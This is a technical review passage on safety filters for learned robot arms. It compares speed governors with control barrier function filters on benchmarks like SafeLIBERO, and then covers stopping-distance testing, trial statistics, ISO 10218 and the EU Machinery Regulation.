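The choice isn't strictly between a governor and a CBF, because a CBF can work through speed alone. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, built such a filter for simulated self-driving cars. A diffusion model plans the car's route, and a tracking controller calculates the steering that follows it. The filter leaves the steering alone and looks for the speed closest to the planned one that meets the CBF condition. With the steering fixed, the barrier changes at a rate $\dot h = b\,v$, so the condition becomes

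$$b\,v \ge -\alpha(h), \qquad v \ge 0.$$

If driving on would close the gap to another car, $b$ is negative and the condition is a speed limit, $v \le \alpha(h)/|b|$. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, this limit is the linear ramp of a directional speed governor. If $b$ is positive, the car may go at any speed. As long as $h$ isn't negative, standing still satisfies the condition, so a solution always exists.

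That last result is weaker than it looks because the formula for $\dot h$ has no term for the other car's motion. A stationary car can satisfy the condition while another drives into it. The speed calculation also has no braking limit, so it may require braking that the tyres can't provide.

PC-Diffuser applies this filter while the diffusion model is still planning. After each round of noise removal, it corrects the speeds in the model's current estimate of the finished plan, adds noise back and lets the model continue. The model can then adapt the rest of the plan to a slower approach, which it can't do if the filter runs only after planning is finished.

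Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser on 68 traffic scenes in which the unfiltered planner had collided, and about 10% still ended in a collision. A competing planner that applied CBF conditions over a longer horizon and could also steer collided in 79%. In one scene, it swerved into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned. Correcting the speed only once, at the end of planning, resulted in collisions in 17% of scenes, so most of the benefit came from the speed-only filter and the rest from repeating the correction. With repeated correction, planning took five times as long as without a filter and produced two plans a second. With a single correction, it took 1.5 times as long.

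Choosing scenes in which the planner had failed exaggerates the improvement somewhat, since a planner that uses random numbers might avoid some of these collisions on a second try. The other cars also followed a simple model that adjusts each car's speed to the vehicle ahead, so stopping was safer than it might be on a real road. Ku and Lyu criticise filters such as PACS and RAIL because the filters' fallback, often emergency braking, can be dangerous in dense traffic. This matters less for an arm on a table, because there is no traffic behind it.

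For the sorting arm, the equivalent would be a governor whose limit the policy can take into account while generating a chunk. At two plans a second, this governor would be too slow to replace the layer that checks every millisecond, but it could run above that layer and reduce how often the layer has to brake.

### A rule for choosing

If two filters are equally safe, the better one completes more tasks per hour. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed and $T$ the average time per attempt. Steering is worth it if

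$$\frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{steer}}} > \frac{p_{\text{slow}}}{p_{\text{steer}}}.$$

In the sorting task, slowing succeeded 1.85 times as often as steering. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, steering would break even only if the slowed arm needed about 66 seconds per attempt, and it needed 33. On Parma's scripted path, the slowed arm took 19 times as long per lap as the combined controller, which still reached 93% of its waypoints. By the inequality, some steering is better there by a wide margin.

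When people come and go around an arm controlled by a learned policy, it is sensible to start by slowing the arm along its path and leaving its speed out of the policy's inputs. If the arm then waits too long, an engineer should first give the filter better information, for example by measuring the person's speed or by checking the planned path as PACS does. Both let the arm move faster without taking it into unfamiliar positions.

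Steering comes after that and needs preparation. The demonstrations should include varied routes, and tests of the policy should start from positions the filter might push the arm into. The deviation also needs a limit, because an arm avoiding a hand can hit the box. A scripted arm needs the limit but not the training, so it can use a combined controller from the start.

The inequality accounts only for the time lost when an attempt fails. A block dropped on someone's foot can also injure them, which is a further reason to prefer slowing near people. However, $T_{\text{slow}}$ depends on the person moving away. If a hand rests between the gripper and the red block for ten minutes, the slowed arm waits for ten minutes, and even a filter that gets around the hand in 43% of its attempts will finish first.

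## Slowing or steering among fixed obstacles

If a mug stands between the sorting arm and its red block, a speed governor stops the arm until someone moves the mug, whereas a hand would usually move away on its own. A filter that steers, such as one based on a control barrier function (CBF), may get the gripper past the mug. Since late 2025, several teams have tested CBF filters on vision-language-action models among fixed obstacles, and on average the filters raised task success. Römer and colleagues, however, found that a CBF filter lowered task success when a person shared the table.

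### The same command again

While the arm is stopped, the camera images and joint angles stay almost the same, so a diffusion policy's action chunks vary mainly because of its random sampling. If each new chunk has a 5% chance of going around the mug, the arm needs 20 chunks on average, or about 4 seconds at five chunks a second. If the chance is 0.1%, it needs more than three minutes on average. One good chunk may not be enough, because the next one can turn back toward the mug.

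Leaving velocities out of the policy's inputs helps a slowed arm but makes a stopped arm harder to free, because the policy can't detect that the arm is stuck.

In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this repetition on a real arm. They gave the GR00T N1.5 model a thermal camera and a depth camera, and placed a CBF filter behind it. The filter represented the arm as a set of spheres and kept them away from surfaces modelled in advance. In one task, the arm had to dig a warm chicken wing out of a box of cat litter. The filter raised the success rate only from 74% to 78%, with 50 trials per setting. When the scoop came too close to the edge of the box, the filter correctly blocked the motion, but the policy often kept commanding similar downward motions instead of lifting the scoop and trying again, so the task failed just as it would have if the scoop had hit the box.

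Steering does not always get a robot past an obstacle. A command to move straight down onto the edge of a box contains little sideways motion for a control barrier function (CBF) filter to keep.

### A benchmark with obstacles and a first filter

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that most of the later tests use. It adds obstacles to 16 simulated manipulation tasks from the older LIBERO benchmark. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Of the four task suites, Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the target object, Goal varies the instruction, and Long combines several subgoals in sequence. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can knock over a bottle and still complete its task.

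The AEGIS filter protects only the gripper assembly, which it encloses in an ellipsoid. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. A second network locates that object in the image, and depth data from two viewpoints give its position and shape. The software fits another ellipsoid around the obstacle, and a CBF-QP keeps the two ellipsoids apart. The CBF-QP follows a fixed rule, but it relies on two learned models to choose and locate the obstacle.

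The team tested AEGIS with the $\pi_{0.5}$ model and compared it only with unfiltered policies. When the filter could change both the position and the orientation of the gripper, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. But task success on the Long suite fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. However, before fitting the obstacle's ellipsoid, their software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. This removes stray readings, but it can also cut off the neck of a bottle, and then the proof no longer applies. The team attributes the remaining collisions mainly to such filtering and to obstacles that the networks misidentified or mislocated. The unprotected parts of the arm also occasionally hit things.

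### Finding the target inside the policy

A vision-language model is too slow to run at every control step, so filters of this kind usually identify the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster source of the same information. The $\pi_{0.5}$ model contains many *attention heads*, components that weight some parts of the input more heavily than others. One of these heads reliably gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to approach. The paper's filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step, exempts the object it indicates, and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS exempts nothing.

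Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the gripper. A trained segmentation network outlines each object, and the software uses depth data to turn the outlines into ellipsoids. It updates each ellipsoid's position at every step but not its shape, so a bottle that tips over keeps an upright ellipsoid. If the CBF-QP has no solution, the robot stops. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. Park and colleagues describe their safety condition as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

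With fixed obstacles, KNOWS completed 57% of episodes without a collision, compared with 16% with no filter. A simpler filter, which received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator but only at the start, did slightly better at 59%. In another level, an obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. KNOWS completed 56% of those episodes without a collision, but the simpler filter completed only 26% because the position it had received was out of date.

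### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

The safety filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects every link of the arm and any object in the gripper. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at the obstacles' surfaces and positive in free space. This function replaces distance in the CBF condition and, unlike distance, has no sudden changes of slope between two obstacles. The filter checks this condition at hundreds of points on the arm and enlarges the obstacles enough to cover the gaps between those points. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points on the object's surface.

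Marking the occupied cells requires no learned model. But on the real arm, a learned detector draws boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it down, and the software clears those boxes from the map so the robot can touch what is inside. A person's fingers could also be inside those boxes, as with any exempted region.

In simulation, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. Most of the advantage over AEGIS came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, the share was 76.7%, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS in the same test. The guarantee holds only if the map covers every obstacle, the motors follow the commanded velocities, and the held object doesn't slip in the gripper. Wilkinson's team attributes the remaining collisions to unseen obstacles, slipping objects and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact.

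They also ran the filter on a Franka FR3 arm that had learned to put a banana into a bowl. The arm completed the task in clutter without a collision, and twice more while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. These are demonstrations, with no success rate over many trials.

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, cover the same parts of the robot with smooth signed distance functions. A trained segmentation network separates the objects, and the filter reconstructs the scene once at the start. The robot disturbed no other object in 97% of episodes and completed 59% of episodes safely, though their collision check differs from Wilkinson's. Their proof applies before the robot grasps an object and while it is holding the object, but not at the moment of grasping, when the object becomes part of the protected robot and may already be too close to its neighbour. VLPSA has a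 similar gap, because an object resting on a table is touching an obstacle when the gripper picks it up.

### Adding a route

AEGIS keeps the gripper out of an obstacle but doesn't plan a way around it. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds that plan. Its filter calculates the path the gripper would follow under the current action chunk. If an obstacle blocks this path, the filter proposes one route on the left and one on the right, each with points where the detour starts, where it ends and where the gripper rejoins the path. It chooses the route with the better score for clearance, progress, length and closeness to the original path. The CBF-QP then favours commands that move the gripper toward the next point, but it must still meet the safety condition.

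The filter checks the gripper's path, but not the rest of the arm, and represents obstacles as ellipsoids. The team doesn't explain how it locates them, so it is unclear how much of that step is learned. The guarantee depends on how accurately the ellipsoids represent the obstacles. About 31% of episodes still ended with a collision.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Compared with AEGIS, safe success rose from 47.2% to 49.7%, which is 8 more episodes out of 320 and could easily be chance. It rose most in the Object suite, from 41% to 55%, but fell in the Goal suite, from 74% to 68%.

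*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that corrects the path earlier, while the model is still generating the chunk. After each round of refinement, the method checks the gripper's whole predicted path and makes the smallest change that meets a CBF condition at every step. The model then refines the corrected version. The method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. But it received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures are identical to those Hu's team published for AEGIS with its own perception. Some of the difference may therefore come from perfect information rather than better planning.

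### Why steering raises success here

The table shows the average results with fixed obstacles. The teams counted collisions in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | No collision | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter → AEGIS | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | – |
| No filter → KNOWS | 17.7% → 72.6% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 15.8% → 56.8% |
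| No filter → VLPSA | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| AEGIS → route-guided repair | 64.7% → 69.1% | 62.8% → 65.0% | 47.2% → 49.7% |

Each team had an interest in its own filter doing well, but Wilkinson's team also tested a competing filter, AEGIS, and found that it raised success from 49% to 68%. This makes the overall finding more credible, though the team gave AEGIS the correct obstacle instead of using a vision-language model to find it.

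Success is higher mainly because collisions on SafeLIBERO ruin tasks. Hu and colleagues describe robots that knock over an obstacle, which then hides the target. In the totals reported by Wilkinson and colleagues, the robot without a filter completed 79% of the episodes in which it hit nothing, but only 40% of those in which it hit something. Crowded layouts probably cause both collisions and other failures, so collisions may not explain the whole difference.

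In Römer's tests with people, by contrast, safety violations hardly affected task success. A filter could therefore prevent few task failures, and it could cause new ones whenever it pushed the robot off its path.

A fixed obstacle also requires less steering than a moving one. The gripper can slide past a mug without retreating, but a CBF filter can push the arm back each time a fast-moving hand returns.

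The KNOWS results with moving obstacles fit this explanation. KNOWS raised average success by 13 points with fixed obstacles, but with moving ones the average was 69% with or without the filter. The filter's effect still varied widely between suites, with success falling by 20 points in Spatial and rising by 30 in Object.

Steering can still take a policy into unfamiliar positions when the obstacles are fixed. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper to heights rare in the training data, and the policy sometimes failed to recover. KNOWS lowered average success from 53% to 42% in the Long suite, and VLPSA lowered it from 50% to 39% in the Object suite. VLPSA's drop occurred partly because the policy, once off its path, tried to pick up objects that the filter was protecting. In Huang and colleagues' tests, which also used a fixed obstacle, steering hurt policies trained only on the direct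 route. On SafeLIBERO, however, the filters prevented more failures than they caused.

### No test of a speed governor

None of these teams included a speed governor, and no published test of one on SafeLIBERO seems to be available, but the existing results allow a rough estimate. In the tests by Wilkinson's team, the unfiltered policy completed 18% of episodes without a collision. A governor leaves the path unchanged, so in most of the other episodes it would either stop the robot in front of the obstacle or prevent a collision in a task that would have failed anyway. Its safe success rate would be near 18%, compared with 52% for VLPSA and 54% for AEGIS.

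The true figure could be higher if new chunks sometimes led around the obstacle, or lower because a governor with a wide margin would stop the robot where it would otherwise have passed safely. This would be easy to test by replacing the CBF-QP with a speed limit in the existing benchmark.

A loosely related test shows how too much caution can reduce success. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) applies a CBF condition to an optimiser that searches for a motion around a fixed obstacle. It reports that the strictest setting, which never let the clearance shrink, changed 91% of the optimiser's steps and almost froze it. The optimiser succeeded in 47% of cases at that setting, compared with 76% at the best one. It could still move sideways or away from the obstacle, whereas a governor that caps total speed would have stopped it completely.

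### Between slowing and steering

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining Streaming Flow Models for Adapting Learned Robot Trajectory Distributions*, describe a method that can slow a learned motion, bend it, or do both. Their Constraint-Aware Streaming Flow (CASF) works with policies that output a velocity at each moment. It multiplies this velocity $v$ by the inverse of a matrix that depends on the distance to the obstacle:

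$$\tilde v = M^{-1} v, \qquad M = I + w\left[\alpha\, n n^{\top} + \beta\,(I - n n^{\top})\right].$$

Here $n$ is the direction of the distance function's gradient, and $w$ falls from 1 near the obstacle to 0 far away. The formula divides the speed toward the obstacle by $1 + w\alpha$ and the speed along its surface by $1 + w\beta$.

Suppose the policy commands 0.8 m/s toward a wall and 0.6 m/s along it, and $w$ is 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 3, the result is 0.2 m/s toward the wall and 0.15 m/s along it. The direction is unchanged, so the method acts like a governor. If $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0, the robot keeps its 0.6 m/s along the wall and turns away from it, much as it would with a CBF filter. An engineer can choose any mixture of the two.

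The method needs no optimisation at each step, but it lacks the guarantee of a CBF. Unless $\alpha$ grows without limit near the surface, some speed toward the obstacle always remains. Like Nav2's slowdown mode, the formula scales the command instead of capping it. It also slows a retreat as much as an approach. With an unpredictable policy, CASF would therefore still need a hard speed limit after it.

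The team tested CASF on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They ran 50 episodes per setting with added obstacles.

| Method | Success, exact positions as input | Success, images as input |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the motion | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| CBF filter | 78.0% | 60.0% |
| CASF | 81.3% | 81.6% |

Long and colleagues also tested CASF and the CBF filter on tracing nine handwritten shapes around obstacles. CASF avoided every obstacle, and the CBF filter did so for nearly all the shapes. For seven of the nine shapes, CASF stayed closer to the original motion than the CBF filter did. On a real arm, CASF got past obstacles during four tasks, including sawing and hammering, but they give no success rates for these tasks. The arm used distance functions that a neural network had learned for each scene, so it was subject to errors in those functions.

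### What to do after a stop

A governor can't free a stuck arm by itself, because it never adds motion. A separate program has to detect that the arm is stuck and choose a response, while the governor continues to limit every command. The arm is probably stuck if the clearance has stayed constant for several seconds and the policy still commands motion toward the obstacle. A changing clearance suggests that a person is moving nearby, so the program should wait. But the distance data can't distinguish a hand resting on the table from a mug, so any response must also be safe near a hand.

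The program can first request a new plan from the policy, since this doesn't move the robot. In the tests of KNOWS, $\pi_{0.5}$ took about a quarter of a second to generate a chunk, so the program could obtain ten in 2.4 seconds and use the first one that leads past the obstacle. If all ten lead into the mug, sampling more with new random numbers probably won't help. Yu and colleagues suggest sending the policy a signal when the filter has blocked its command. The training data must include this signal for the policy to learn how to respond to it. They also suggest adding demonstrations of failed attempts followed by a retry.

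They also suggest backing away along the positions the arm has just passed through. These positions are available to the policy, and the arm fitted through them moments ago. Backing up 10 centimetres at 0.1 m/s takes one second. Someone may have reached in behind the arm in the meantime, so the governor must check the retreat as well. The retreat also needs to end with a new plan, or the arm may return to the mug along the same path.

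If that fails, the program can hand over to a conventional planner that finds a route around the obstacle and then returns control to the policy. The planner needs a map of the scene and a point at which to rejoin the policy's path. It can take that point from the action chunk, as route-guided repair does, but a half-second chunk at 0.5 m/s covers only 25 centimetres, enough to get past a mug but not a large box. A planner also can't help if the policy is reaching for the wrong object, and in that case stopping is the correct result.

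When the arm gets stuck, the last resort is to call a person. If this happens in one task in 20 and the person needs a minute to clear the way, the average task takes 3 seconds longer, a small delay for a sorting task that takes about 33 seconds. In a scene as cluttered as SafeLIBERO, where about four in five unfiltered episodes involve a collision, calling a person could add 48 seconds to the average task, and a filter that steers would be worth the extra work.

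The policy's attention may predict failure early. In 80 episodes from the Long suite, Park's team measured how strongly the attention head in KNOWS focused on the correct object early on. A randomly chosen successful episode showed stronger focus than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. A program could use this signal to call for help before the arm gets stuck, though the team tested it on only one model and in simulation.

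Calling a person creates a new risk. When the person lifts the mug away, the clearance grows and the governor lets the arm move again while the person's hand is still beside the gripper. The arm should therefore stay stopped until the person has stepped back and pressed a restart button.

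## Testing and certifying the layer

The proof behind a speed governor shows that a modeled arm will be at rest in any collision if it brakes at 2.5 m/s² or better, reacts within 0.15 seconds and receives correct distances. Engineers must measure whether the real arm meets these assumptions. They still need the proof because nobody can test every sequence of commands.

### Stopping distance and delay

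Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe how they measured a robot's stopping performance at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their robot hung from an overhead rail and drove past a light-beam sensor, which triggered a stop within 0.3 milliseconds. They repeated this at speeds up to 2 m/s and recorded where the robot came to rest. If $x_0$ is the trigger position, the rest position at speed $v$ is

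$$x = x_0 + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

so fitting a quadratic curve to the results gives both the reaction time $t_r$ and the deceleration $a$. The method doesn't require access to the robot's controller. The team found a reaction time of 0.113 seconds and a deceleration of 5.0 m/s². The pessimistic ends of their 99.9% confidence ranges were 0.132 seconds and 4.55 m/s².

A governor should use the pessimistic values, which add about 3 centimetres to the stopping distance at 1 m/s. Even these may be too optimistic, because the confidence range describes only the uncertainty of the fitted curve. The range narrows as more data are collected, but a single stop can still be much longer than the curve predicts. The engineer should therefore also keep the longest stop measured.

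The NIST test moved the robot only along its rail. An arm like the one in the sorting task needs the same test at top speed, fully extended and carrying its heaviest load. In some runs it should also move downward, because gravity then works against the brakes.

To measure the sensing delay, Szabo's team replaced the light beam with the laser scanners used in the safety system. The extra distance the robot travelled, divided by its speed, gives the detection time. They report 0.251 seconds, more than twice the robot's own reaction time, but the stop positions they print for the two sensors barely differ, so a reader can't reproduce this figure. The team had not optimised the data links, and they say a real application would need shorter delays. With their total delay of 0.364 seconds instead of 0.15, the example arm's speed limit one metre from an approaching person would fall from 0.56 to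 0.16 m/s.

The delay also depends on when the person appears between two camera images and on how busy the computer is, so an engineer needs to repeat the test several hundred times and should use the longest measured delay, not the average.

### Dark, thin and shiny objects

A simple detection test uses rods of different thicknesses with surfaces of black cloth, matt white or polished metal. The engineer places them at known distances throughout the monitored space, including its edges, and repeats the test in bright sunlight and dim light. If the layer has to protect fingers, the thinnest rod should be about as thick as a finger.

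The test should also include changes to the room. The NIST tracker recorded the stationary objects once and then ignored the places where they stood. If someone moved a conveyor, a person could walk through its old position undetected. The software could also calculate which areas people or objects blocked from the scanners' view, but it could not pass this information to the part that stopped the robot. To find faults like these, the engineer can move the table and put a dummy where it stood, or have one dummy approach from behind another.

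### Approach tests with a mannequin

The next test checks the whole chain. Szabo's team pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform toward the robot while the robot moved back and forth over about two metres. Six infrared cameras tracked both, with a maximum error of 5.3 centimetres. The cameras were separate from the safety system, so the test could reveal errors in the system's own distances.

The robot failed if it was still moving when its distance from the person fell below 1.15 metres, the sum of 0.9 metres around the person and 0.25 metres around the robot. When the system used measured speeds, the robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s but not at 2.0 m/s.

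The team suggests that errors in the mannequin's position caused the overshoot. Another possible cause is the stopping threshold, which is 2.15 metres in the team's worked example. That figure includes the 0.9 metres around the person but not the 0.25 metres around the robot. If the software also left out the distance around the robot, it triggered every stop 0.25 metres too late.

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to an accident. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposes a metric that also grades failures. It encloses the robot and the obstacle in simple shapes and, if these collide, reports the percentage of volume that overlaps. It also covers the effect on productivity. An American technical report, *RIA TR R15.1006-202X*, will give non-binding guidance on how to validate separation distances. StandICT.eu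 lists it as under development.

### Bad commands and broken parts

To test whether the layer works whatever the policy does, the engineer can replace the policy with a program that sends bad commands. Random commands are a useful first test, but they tend to cancel out and rarely drive the arm at full speed toward anything. The program should send worst-case commands too, including full speed toward the dummy, a reversal at every step and maximum acceleration just after each check. It should also send values that aren't numbers, deliver chunks late and, in some tests, send nothing.

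The governor's software can run through millions of such commands without the robot. At a thousand checks a second, one hour covers 3.6 million. These tests find programming errors, such as the negative square root inside the margin, but do not test the brakes. Testing the brakes requires a shorter series on the real arm, with a foam dummy.

The last tests deliberately cause faults. In one test, the engineer unplugs the sensor. In another, the engineer makes it repeat an old image, which is harder to detect because data keep arriving. Other runs overload the processor, flood the network and pause the governor's program while the arm moves. The tests should also include a power cut, since the gripper may drop whatever it holds.

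| Test | What to record | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at full load, speed and reach | Speed at the trigger, rest position, time to standstill | Any stop longer than the governor assumes |
| Delay from sensor to brake | When the target appears and when the arm starts to slow | Any delay longer than the assumed reaction time |
| Dark, thin and shiny objects | True distance, measured distance, missing readings | A missed object, or an error larger than the margin allows |
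| Mannequin approach | Positions and speeds from a separate tracking system | The arm is still moving at the minimum distance |
| Random and worst-case commands | Command, measured speed and limit in every cycle | The arm exceeds the limit by more than the margin covers |
| Sensor cut or frozen | Time and distance from the fault to standstill | The arm travels further than the margin covers, or restarts unsafely |
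| Computer overloaded | Length of every cycle, missed cycles, time to standstill | The arm keeps its last speed after the permitted delay |

### How many trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

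To claim that the sorting arm is still moving at contact in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches by a hand, an engineer needs 2,995 test approaches without a failure. This takes about 17 hours with a dummy hand on a rail that makes one approach every 20 seconds, each from a random direction and at a random moment. If one approach fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 in total.

Testing could feasibly show a failure rate below one in a thousand, but that would be a weak safety claim because a person who reaches toward the arm 500 times per shift could still suffer a contact every second shift. To show a rate below one in a million, the rig would have to run without a failure for almost two years.

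Römer and colleagues' filter had no violations in 120 runs on the real arm. By the same calculation, that result alone excludes only violation rates above about 2.5% per run. LBA-CBF's eight flights without a violation exclude only rates above 31%. The much stronger claims for these filters depend on their proofs and assumptions.

The trials must also resemble actual use. Three thousand approaches by the same white dummy hand in the same light provide little evidence of how the layer will perform with other hands or in other lighting.

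Safety engineers usually state failure rates per hour. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine control systems, defines five *performance levels*, from a to e. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work if needed. The table converts these limits into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | At the ceiling, one failure in | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
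|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0001 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| b | 0.00001 | 11 years | 34 years |
| c | 0.000003 | 38 years | 114 years |
| d | 0.000001 | 114 years | 342 years |
| e | 0.0000001 | 1,140 years | 3,420 years |

Level d is common for the safety functions of industrial robots. Running a hundred arms day and night could demonstrate that level in about three and a half years, but the test would have to start over after any relevant change to the hardware or software.

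Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the components' known failure rates, the circuit's structure, and the share of faults that self-tests catch. This calculation can't predict design mistakes, which strict rules for writing and checking the software are meant to prevent. It also doesn't cover a margin that is too small or a sleeve that the camera can't see, so a certified layer still needs the tests above.

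### What ISO 10218 asks for

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper and the objects it handles. In Universal Robots' interview *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the standard's revision, says Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from only a few. She expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027. She also points out that Part 2 applies to whoever puts the application together, so a factory that installs its own arm has to follow it.

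The 2011 edition normally required performance level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* reports that the 2025 edition describes these requirements in more detail, follows the newest version of ISO 13849-1 and adds a table for checking each requirement. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on the performance of safety functions, fault detection, parameter settings, speed monitoring, and the settings for the load and the tool's position, all of which a governor depends on.

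The separation-distance formula for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is now binding, but it was still a draft when Szabo's team used it in 2012. The draft rules only provided for stopping the robot and did not account for whether the person was approaching or leaving. The team experimented with slowing the robot as well, which shortened the required distance and let the person see that the tracking worked.

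According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the exclusions in Part 1 of ISO 10218 include service robots for the public, consumer products for the home and applications with mobile platforms. A household robot or a robotic guide dog may use the same formula, but its maker can't rely on the standard to show that it is safe.

### Certified sensors and ordinary computers

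A safety function includes everything from the sensor to the brakes, so its failure rate is the sum of the rates of its parts. If the sensor, the controller and the brakes each fail dangerously 0.0000004 times an hour, each meets level d, but their combined rate of 0.0000012 only meets level c.

Factories mostly use certified laser scanners, which monitor only a flat plane. IEC TS 61496-4-3 is a technical specification for protective devices that use stereo cameras, which can monitor a volume. The certificate for such a device applies to a stated detection zone, object size and set of operating conditions. If the certificate covers objects the size of an arm, the layer can't depend on the camera to detect a finger. The certificate also doesn't cover a neural network that an integrator later adds to process the images.

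A research governor on an ordinary computer doesn't meet these requirements, however good its formula is. If the operating system freezes or a memory fault corrupts the speed limit, there is no second channel to detect the fault and stop the arm. Nav2's Collision Monitor has the same limitation, so a person's safety shouldn't depend on it alone.

A practical solution is to divide the work between a certified safety controller and the research governor. The controller stops the arm if its measured speed exceeds the permitted speed. The governor runs above the controller and slows the arm smoothly, so that the certified stop rarely triggers. Bajrami and colleagues' robot cells used this arrangement, with a speed ramp outside a certified protective field. The drawback is that the certified sensor determines how fast the arm may move near people, even if a better but uncertified camera would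 justify a higher speed.

The SSM formula is simple enough to run on a safety controller, where two processors calculate the limit separately and stop the arm if they disagree. A control barrier function filter that needs a solver is probably harder to certify, because the manufacturer would have to show that the solver always finishes in time and that the arm stops safely if there is no solution.

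This kind of certification covers the safety function, not the program that commands the robot. A company can therefore combine certified parts with a learned policy that no one has certified. A buyer told that such a robot is "certified" should ask which function the certificate covers and under what conditions.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It treats software as a safety component if a company sells it separately to fulfil a safety function. It also covers safety functions built into a machine, and companies that build machines for their own use. Machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt, and this exemption probably covers many of the robots in published experiments.

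Several requirements suit a fixed rule well. If a component of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that creates a hazard, and the machine must keep a record of its safety software versions for five years. But a held object must also not fall, and a speed governor can't ensure that by itself.

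The way a manufacturer has to prove conformity depends on the type of safety function.

| Safety function | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule built into a robot arm | The manufacturer |
| Logic unit or person detector sold separately, without "self-evolving" machine learning | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise an independent body |
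| Any safety function with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning | Always an independent body |

A *harmonised* standard is one that the European Commission requested and whose reference it has published in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that follows such a standard is legally presumed to conform. Publication by ISO does not by itself give ISO 10218:2025 this status.

If a separate layer protects people, the sorting policy doesn't fulfil a safety function, so it shouldn't trigger the strictest procedure. The fixed rule shouldn't trigger it either. But a neural network that supplies the distance to a person is part of the safety function.

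It is unclear whether that network counts as "self-evolving" if its weights are fixed after training. Intertek (2025) argues that what a trained system can do matters more than when it learned. The copy of this article on the Cristal Standards site (2025) concludes that most machine-learning components will probably fall under the stricter rules. Intertek sells testing services, so it has an interest in this reading. The regulation gives some support to the opposite view because it requires manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's intended evolution after sale, and a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve.

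The Commission's guide isn't legally binding, but it might eventually settle the question in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the Commission's guide were available by November 2026, but that the group writing it had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Until the group does, a manufacturer with a learned person detector should plan for an independent assessment.

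The 2026 amendments didn't resolve this either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments don't change the January 2027 date or the list of products that need an independent assessment.

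KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls it "concerning" because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once did. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), which gives vision systems that detect humans as an example, says that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply.

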